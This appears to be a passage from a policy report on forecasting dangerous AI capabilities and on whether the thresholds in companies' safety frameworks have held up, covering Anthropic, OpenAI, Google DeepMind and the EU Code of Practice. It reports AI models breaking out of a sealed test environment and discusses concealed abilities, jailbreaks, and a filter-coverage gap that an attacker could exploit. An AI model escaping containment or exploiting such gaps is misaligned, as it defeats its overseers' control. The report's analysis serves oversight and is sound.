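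For safety, the all-or-nothing measure often matters most. A program meant to break into a hospital's network does no damage if its last step fails. Scores that give partial credit can still serve as an early warning, but a developer who declares that a model "cannot" complete such an attack is making a claim about the whole sequence of steps.

### Forecasts from abilities that are already visible

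Forecasting is easiest when small models can already do part of a task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes a two-stage approach to Chen and colleagues. The developer first predicts the large model's loss from its training compute (the total number of calculations used in training), then uses results from smaller models to convert that loss into a task score, with each stage adding some error.

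Another approach predicts task accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the logarithm of task accuracy follows a simple power law in compute, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays the same. The evidence comes from 130 experiments on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters.

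Hu and colleagues doubt that any single formula fits every task. They trained a neural network to extend the accuracy curves of publicly available models. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Although this average error is small, the error on a task that a regulator cares about could be much larger.

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed a method that uses the benchmark scores of many existing models from different developers, so forecasters don't have to train a new series of models. A few underlying abilities, such as general knowledge and programming, explain most of the differences between those scores. Model families differ in how efficiently they convert training compute into these abilities. The forecaster estimates this efficiency for one family, then predicts how a larger model in that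 family will do on a harder task.

This method is weaker when developers train their models differently after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that this later training brings out latent abilities, so models with similar pretraining compute can score very differently. It therefore estimates the upper edge of scores at a given level of compute. That is more useful than the average for setting a capability ceiling, but some models will still score above it.

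### Finding an ability before it appears

None of these methods helps much if every existing model scores at chance level. To get a signal from such models, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on a task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in still weaker ones.

They used 3-billion-parameter models from an open series called OpenLLaMA, saved at different points during training. They fine-tuned these on varying amounts of data for each task and recorded where scores began to rise. If L is a model's pretraining loss and D is the amount of fine-tuning data, their equation for the score is

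score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

where

E(D) = k · (log D)ᵅ + C

B is roughly the score from guessing, and A determines how quickly the score rises. The ability appears when the loss falls below E(D). The researchers extended the curve for E(D) down to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. They checked these predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

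The predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true starting point on all four benchmarks. Snell and colleagues then removed the most advanced of the small models and repeated the predictions to find out how early they could have made them.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
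| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues contrast this factor of 4.3 with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for predicting an ability its smaller models already showed. If a developer uses four times as much compute for each new generation, a factor of 1,000 covers about five generations and a factor of 4.3 covers one.

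Training data can also change when an ability appears. A second OpenLLaMA series, which differed from the first only in its training data, became able to answer the MMLU questions earlier. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed this difference.

They also applied the method to a harder case, a set of difficult programming problems of which Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without training a larger model on the same data.

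### Giving small models part of the answer

The best recent result comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which made the test easier instead of changing the model. In one version, the prompt contained the first part of a worked solution. In another, it contained the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model influenced each word the small model chose.

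Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored close to zero without help. Hints also had much the same effect as a larger model, so the researchers could fit both in one equation:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute (to base 10), H is the size of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and F is the score from luck. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts hint size into an equivalent increase in C. If it were 4, showing half the solution (H = 0.5) would help as much as multiplying training compute by 100. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

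They tried this on a series of models whose training compute ranged from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ calculations. Without hints, the models showed no real ability on GSM8K until 10²². When half the words of the solution were visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ upwards scored above 7%. Using the teacher method and models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations, they predicted the 25.9% score of the largest model, which was trained with 1,000 times as much compute, to within three points.

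A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low. It predicted too high a score when fitted to only the three smallest models. Across several model families and three mathematics and expert-knowledge benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

These results are impressive, but each prediction concerned a model that already existed, and the largest model in the main experiment was still poor at school mathematics. The main examples also leave out cases in which every model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method predicts an ability that never appears.

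For dangerous abilities, the larger problem is that someone must already have a worked solution, which also limits fine-tuning as a test. The method doesn't require a very advanced model, since the teacher in the main experiment was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with the solution in its prompt. For fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues often needed a few hundred examples of the task. Both methods therefore work best for a known task that experts can already do, such as finding a familiar type of security flaw.

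### What changes after pretraining

Most scaling laws treat pretraining compute as the main cause of ability. That was a fair approximation when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. They now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Models can also use much more computation on each question after release. Larger token budgets added about 12 points on two of the benchmarks in the previous section, with no change to the models.

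Forecasts have begun to include reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one law to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and tests it by leaving out all the models of one size and predicting their results from the rest. The four sizes used to fit the law ran from 20 million to 680 million parameters. The paper also predicts results for models of one and two billion parameters, which are still tiny by commercial standards, and warns that the error for these is probably at least as large as for the biggest size tested.

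Pretraining compute can be a misleading guide to new abilities, as 2025 showed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that no leading company did a training run that year substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out in February. The paper stresses that this is very uncertain because companies reveal little about their training. If the estimate is right, a forecast based on the size of the largest run would have predicted little progress. Yet the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later. Much of that rise came with a single model, OpenAI's o3, which combined reinforcement learning with long reasoning before each answer and scored 24%.

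A useful forecast therefore has to specify the planned reinforcement learning, the tools and the computation allowed per question, as well as the model's size. The developer controls these before release, but afterwards users may connect new tools or pay for longer attempts.

### How dated forecasts have fared

A scaling law predicts what a model will do if the developer trains it in a specified way. People who forecast the state of AI on a given date must also guess how much developers will spend and what they will invent, and some of these guesses have been far off.

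In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, made predictions about AI and other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they underestimated AI progress on all four of its main AI benchmarks. Specialists gave a 21% probability to the score that AI reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and superforecasters gave it 9%. AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

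An unlikely event can happen without the forecast having been wrong, and these four results are related because the same advances helped with several of them. Still, the errors were all in the same direction. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends, although many of the questions, which also covered other subjects, were about things that changed slowly.

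Forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate in a later survey. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
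| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were right about FrontierMath but overestimated performance on software repairs. Their largest error was on hacking, which they underestimated by 20 points. Most of them expected rapid progress in AI, so a more typical group might have been further off.

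The respondents' forecasts about danger, which are the most relevant to capability ceilings, were also less accurate than their forecasts for most of the benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI attributes the low estimate to many respondents doubting that models could give real help to people with only basic training. Specialists also underestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI crossed one critical threshold in a biosecurity study in early 2025, although most of the experts had not expected this until 2030.

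Forecasts made in 2025 often proved too cautious as well. Todd (2026) scores 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. It reached 94% by September 2026. In April 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take people three hours with 80% reliability, which most forecasters had expected by the end of that year.

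Forecasts about unsolved mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found more optimism a year later, when the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026, Todd reports, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids flow.

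Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that progress on its numerical predictions in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

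Making every forecast more aggressive wouldn't correct these errors, because it would have made the software forecasts worse. Forecasting a wider range and having safeguards ready for its early end would help more.

### The European duty to forecast

European rules already ask developers to make such forecasts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Companies that sign the code define tiers for each systemic risk and describe the safeguards each tier requires.

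Under Measure 1.1, a company must also estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on estimates made jointly with other companies. It must explain its reasoning, including the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a developer whose best model is in the second tier for cyberattacks might estimate a 20% chance of reaching the third tier by June 2027 and a 60% chance by December 2027, and state how much training compute and reinforcement learning it assumed.

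The company must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains these estimates. It must review the framework at least every 12 months, considering how it expects to develop its models over the following year. The Code also tells companies to consider the computing resources available when people use a model, so an estimate based only on training compute would be incomplete.

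Companies that had signed the Code discussed these forecasts with the Commission in March 2026. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that they considered combining estimates from different companies into a regularly updated view of the whole industry. Research organisations presented possible methods, and the participants left the details for later.

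Some evidence supports combining forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual one, though it did not beat extending existing trends. Combining forecasts helps more when companies make different mistakes. If nine companies each have a typical error of 12 months and their errors are unrelated, the error of their average is about four months. If half of the variance comes from something they all got wrong, such as the effect of a new training method, the error of the average is about nine months. The history of underestimates suggests that shared errors are common.

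The companies also define their own tiers, so one company's third tier may describe a different ability from another's. The average of their forecasts would mean little unless they all forecast the same event, such as a model that can carry out a specified type of attack without help. It also matters whether companies have kept to the thresholds they set for themselves, because a forecast of crossing a threshold is only as useful as the threshold itself.

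Measure 1.1 sets no standard of accuracy. A company meets the requirement if it gives a plausible argument for its estimated date, even if the model arrives a year before that date. The AI Office could compare each company's estimates with what happened, but models cross new tiers so rarely that it would take years to tell whether a company was forecasting poorly or had been unlucky.

A developer can reduce its dependence on long forecasts by making several short ones during training. Snell and colleagues' method works on saved versions of a single model, so a developer could pause after using a quarter of the planned compute, fine-tune the unfinished model on a dangerous task and predict whether the ability will appear before training ends. For tasks on which the method can predict only up to about twice the compute already used, the developer would have to check again a little past the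 halfway point. The Code already requires lighter tests at "trigger points" that companies may define by training compute. Before training starts, the developer could publish those points and the results that would make it stop, though this promise would cover only the abilities that someone had thought to test.

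## Have AI companies' declared capability thresholds held up?

A forecast or a test result is useful only if someone acts on it. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models have published documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that set out when they will act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the research blog of GovAI, which studies AI governance.

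A framework is a set of if-then promises. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. These might include filters on the model's answers and better protection of its weights against theft. The company then tests its models to see whether they have reached the threshold. If it announces that a model has not, it is declaring a capability ceiling, and it faces all the difficulties of showing what a model cannot do.

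### How companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, quotes OpenAI's definitions of High. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and the wording below comes from its September 2025 framework.

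| Threshold | Central wording | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Whether a well-funded team could succeed without a world-leading specialist |
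| Anthropic: automated AI research | Could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress runs at "double the rate" | How fast progress would have been without AI |
| OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | How well novices would do with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Which bottlenecks count, and how well protected the targets are |
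| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How likely and how large attacks would be with and without the model |

Some of these thresholds are more exact than they look. For novel weapons, Anthropic explains in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that the specialists number perhaps a few hundred, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. But a direct test would require such a team to try to build a weapon that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Companies therefore use substitutes, such as written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and the opinions of experts who have worked with the model. An outsider could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold if it were far above or below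 it, but probably not if it were close.

Hacking is easier to judge because anyone with the right skills can check whether an attack on a well-protected system works. Even so, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High level for cybersecurity as vague. It also objects that the definition covers only models that can automate attacks, although a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could do that.

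The research threshold depends on comparing Anthropic's actual progress with what its staff would have achieved without AI. The company can measure its actual progress, at least roughly, but it has to estimate the progress without AI because nobody can observe it. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

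### Thresholds compared with the pass marks in a PCCP

Under a PCCP, a manufacturer sets its tests and pass marks before retraining, and it usually needs the FDA's permission to relax them.

Anthropic's first policy was closer to this approach than its current policy is. It called for spending 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation and for keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both figures. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests can miss new risks or signal danger too early, that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that it could not yet justify a precise buffer scientifically.

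These are good reasons. Testers learn little from a biology quiz once every new model passes it, while a recorded episode of instability is as useful for testing an alarm next year as it is today. But the company now chooses much of its evidence after it has seen the model. In the FDA's ventilator example, a manufacturer that switched to a different reference standard needed a new application, even though its plan included the change itself. Anthropic's board can approve a new threshold without a regulator's agreement, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

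### The Claude Opus 4 decision

The first major test of Anthropic's policy came in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all earlier models had used ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

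The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The tests of Opus 4 included virology problems, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, probing by experts, and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model could give the dangerous level of help, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

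This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. Anthropic accepted extra costs without proof that the model was dangerous, and it later credited the policy with pushing it to develop better filters. But eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that weapons makers were more likely to get round the model's restrictions with a jailbreak than to steal its weights. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as the company first had to meet it.

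### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. Anthropic (2026) said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and gave biology as its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

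Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company has little to persuade them with if it is unsure whether its model has crossed one. Another reason was that Anthropic might be unable to build alone some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels, such as security against the most capable government hackers. It also argued that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful developers continued.

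The old policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, though it decides for itself whether it has such a lead.

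Williams and Freund were critical at first and became more positive. They worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But the old commitment allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

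That incentive makes a declaration less credible even when the company is honest. A manufacturer that must withdraw its alarm if sensitivity falls below 88% also has a reason to hope for a good result, but the pass mark leaves it little room for interpretation. When the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is ambiguous, an AI company can conclude that it hasn't without saying anything false. Version 3 weakens the incentive by reducing the burden of admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, but the admission then commits the company to less.

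### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

Critics also object that Anthropic has changed its thresholds when models came close to them. The one for automated AI research has changed most.

| Policy | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher; a second, higher threshold covers a dramatic acceleration of progress |
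| Version 3.0, February 2026 | The model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Version 3.1, April 2026 | The model can replace the whole research staff, or AI doubles the rate of progress compared with what it would be without AI |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold. It added that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

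The testing organisation METR then reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models automating research was very low. That could be right, but a survey of 16 employees of the company that built the model is a weak basis for a declared ceiling. METR (2026) said in a note introducing its reviews that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

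The July change settled how to treat a case in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose AI progress has been ninefold a year and would now slow to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. A ninefold gain would take two years at the slower rate, so the tools have doubled the rate of progress. That would have counted as a doubling under the April wording, but it does not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

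Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had set the threshold at models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new threshold applies only to models that can substitute for scarce experts, which is a higher bar. But it also covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one covered only damage far beyond that, so in this respect it is stricter on the company.

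In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic would have found it much harder to make both statements under the April wording, at least about the most destructive weapons.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that experts are a reasonable main concern but worries about considering only that route to a weapon. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, thezvi expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. But thezvi expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically stays below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far seem good.

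Companies would be less willing to write strict rules if they could never relax them. Anthropic also publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes, so outsiders can compare them. Still, a threshold does little to bind a company that can reword it while assessing a model that is close to reaching it. Requiring new wording to apply only to later models would solve much of this problem.

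### Precaution at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has often classified models as dangerous without being sure that they were. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. A month later it did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

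In December 2025 the company extended this approach to hacking, saying it was planning as though every new model might reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. When scores rise that fast, a declaration that a model lacks an ability may be out of date within one release, so it makes sense to prepare safeguards before test results require them.

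In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, one level above the High rating it had given its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra and said that the model met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections and released the model widely. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level, but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

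Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert level below each critical capability level, so that the company has time to respond before a model reaches the critical level. In August 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had reached the critical level, but it added safeguards as a precaution. An alert level helps only if models do not go from below it to the critical level between one test and the next.

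### Decisions on models released in 2026

Anthropic now calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. The decisions below come from Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6.

| Model | Abilities the company assumed or found | Thresholds it declared uncrossed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 | CB-2, a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
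| Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 | CB-2 and automated AI research |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry | Critical in cybersecurity, High in AI self-improvement |

Anthropic wrote that it was treating Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, and later judged that Mythos 5.1 did have them. OpenAI likewise went from being unable to rule out Critical to finding that Astra had reached it. These findings suggest that both companies were right to take precautions early.

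The remaining declarations concern harder tasks, which fewer people are qualified to judge. An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision on CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on the model's failure to give expert-level ideas, strategic judgement and reliable technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If 30% of qualified chemists would find that the model could replace a rare specialist, the chance that three chosen at random would all miss this is 0.7³, or about 34%.

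### Has a company been wrong about a missing ability?

No company seems to have publicly admitted that a model had already crossed a capability threshold when the company said it hadn't. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because outsiders can rarely prove that a model has crossed a vaguely worded threshold, and the wording may have changed by the time better evidence arrives.

GPT-5.6 comes closest. OpenAI declared it below Critical because Sol and a companion model could find weaknesses and parts of attacks in tests, but could not complete attacks on well-protected targets on their own. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that Sol and a more powerful unreleased model had broken out of a sealed test environment. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

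The breakout does not show that Sol had reached Critical, because the stronger model may have done the difficult part and one incident does not establish an ability to attack many protected systems. Still, the incident is an example of how an unplanned event can reveal more than a test. To check OpenAI's declaration, a tester would need to know which model did what and whether Sol could repeat the breakout alone.

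Overestimates of a model's capability are just as hard to detect. If a company assumes that a model can help a novice make a weapon, and adds safeguards that work, nobody learns whether the novice would have succeeded without them. Anthropic's laboratory trial had ambiguous results, which suggests that even an expensive study may not settle the question.

### The European duty to test as attackers would

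The EU's Code of Practice also sets a standard for elicitation. Signatories must test in ways that minimise the risk of missing an ability, including one that a model conceals. When they test for misuse, their methods must match what realistic misusers could do. For example, if attackers could fine-tune a model, testers should do the same, and an afternoon of questions in a chat window would not be enough if attackers could spend a month and connect the model to specialist software.

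An outsider can check this only if the company describes both the attackers it has in mind and its own testers. Published reports include only part of that information. Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 concerns the model without safeguards, which is the right version to assess if an attacker might get round them. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it believed the risk of having badly underestimated the models was low. For Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR could say only that the number of experts "may" have been below ten, so even a specialist reader could not determine the size of the effort from the public evidence.

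Companies send the EU's AI Office fuller reports than they publish. The Code requires them to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore be able to judge whether the tests matched the attackers, but researchers and customers can't do so without the fuller reports.

### Assuming the ability and relying on safeguards

For known weapons and hacking, Anthropic and OpenAI have largely stopped arguing that their best models lack the dangerous ability. They now assume or have found that the models have it, and argue that their safeguards will keep people from using it.

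With this approach, the company does not have to prove that its model lacks a capability, and it can act before slow studies are finished. If it is too cautious, the main downsides are extra computation and some refusals of harmless requests. Safeguards are also easier to test than a lack of capability, because testers can count how many forbidden requests get past a filter, fix the weaknesses and try again. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which a few participants in its public contest defeated.

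But the filters work only when they are running, and in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months they had not covered the platforms where contractors talk to and rate its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access, and a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of flagged conversations. Many of the outside firms that hired the contractors could not have screened out even people with modest skills who wanted to build a weapon.

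Anthropic had another Claude model search the conversations. Of the 1,197 it flagged as high risk, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. These findings are reassuring, but they depend on how well the searching model detected dangerous content.

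Small gaps in coverage can matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests but 2% of requests never pass through it. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the share that gets through is

0.98 × 1% + 2% ≈ 3%

This is about three times the rate expected from a test of the filter. An attacker who knew about the gap would send every request through it, so the filter would stop none of them.

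The discovery also led Anthropic to revise its February 2026 declaration, which had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now says that the risk at that time was low. The error was in its account of its safeguards, not in its tests of what the models could do. Anthropic also concluded that other, similar undiscovered problems were more likely.

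A declaration based on safeguards also depends on the company's security, because filters do not restrict someone who steals the weights. Developers who publish their weights cannot base a declaration on safeguards, so theirs still depends on what the model can do.

A company that assumes its model has crossed one capability threshold may still have to show that it has not crossed the next. Anthropic no longer needs to show that Mythos 5.1 cannot help with known weapons, but it does need to show that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel ones. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI has no higher threshold to rule out, because Critical is the highest level in its framework, so its case for releasing Astra depends on whether the protections work.

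## Who checks a declaration, and what happens when it is false?

AI companies choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results. Device manufacturers have a similar role once the FDA has authorised a change plan. Both gain from the declarations they make.

The alarm's manufacturer has a reason to overstate the performance floor, because it will sell more alarms if it declares a detection rate of 90% instead of 85%. A company declaring a capability ceiling has a reason to understate what its model can do, because admitting to a dangerous ability can lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release. These motives sometimes conflict, since a company that advertises its model as an expert programmer will find it harder to argue that the model is a poor hacker.

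The developer also knows more than its regulator. It has seen the tests that went badly, the versions it discarded and the complaints from early customers, and it usually decides how much of this to share.

### What makes a false claim expensive

Suppose a false claim of 90% would earn the alarm's manufacturer an extra $5 million. If q is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty, the claim loses money on average only when

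q × F > $5 million

With a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $50 million. If better checks raise the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $10 million is enough. Improving detection is often more practical than raising fines, since a small company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets.

A penalty can also help buyers tell good products from bad ones. Suppose alarm manufacturers promise to pay hospitals $10 million if an independent audit finds a detection rate below 90%. The maker of a good alarm, with a 2% chance of failing the audit, expects to pay $200,000, while the maker of a poor alarm, with a 60% chance, expects to pay $6 million, more than the false claim would earn.

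Giving outside assessors access to a system raises the chance of detecting a false declaration because they can repeat the developer's tests. Inspectors who read records of failed tests also raise that chance. Liability makes the developer pay people harmed by a false claim, but those people must usually first show that the system caused the harm. A company with one product can lose all its revenue if it loses permission to sell. The FDA can withdraw that permission when a device departs from its authorised change plan, but only if someone notices the departure.

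### What recalls of AI devices show

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a device that breaks FDA rules. The correction may be a software fix, so hospitals do not always have to stop using the device.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked the 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. It counted each pairing of a device and a recall number as one event, so one fault could produce several events. It found 182 events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%).

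| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recall events | Units affected |
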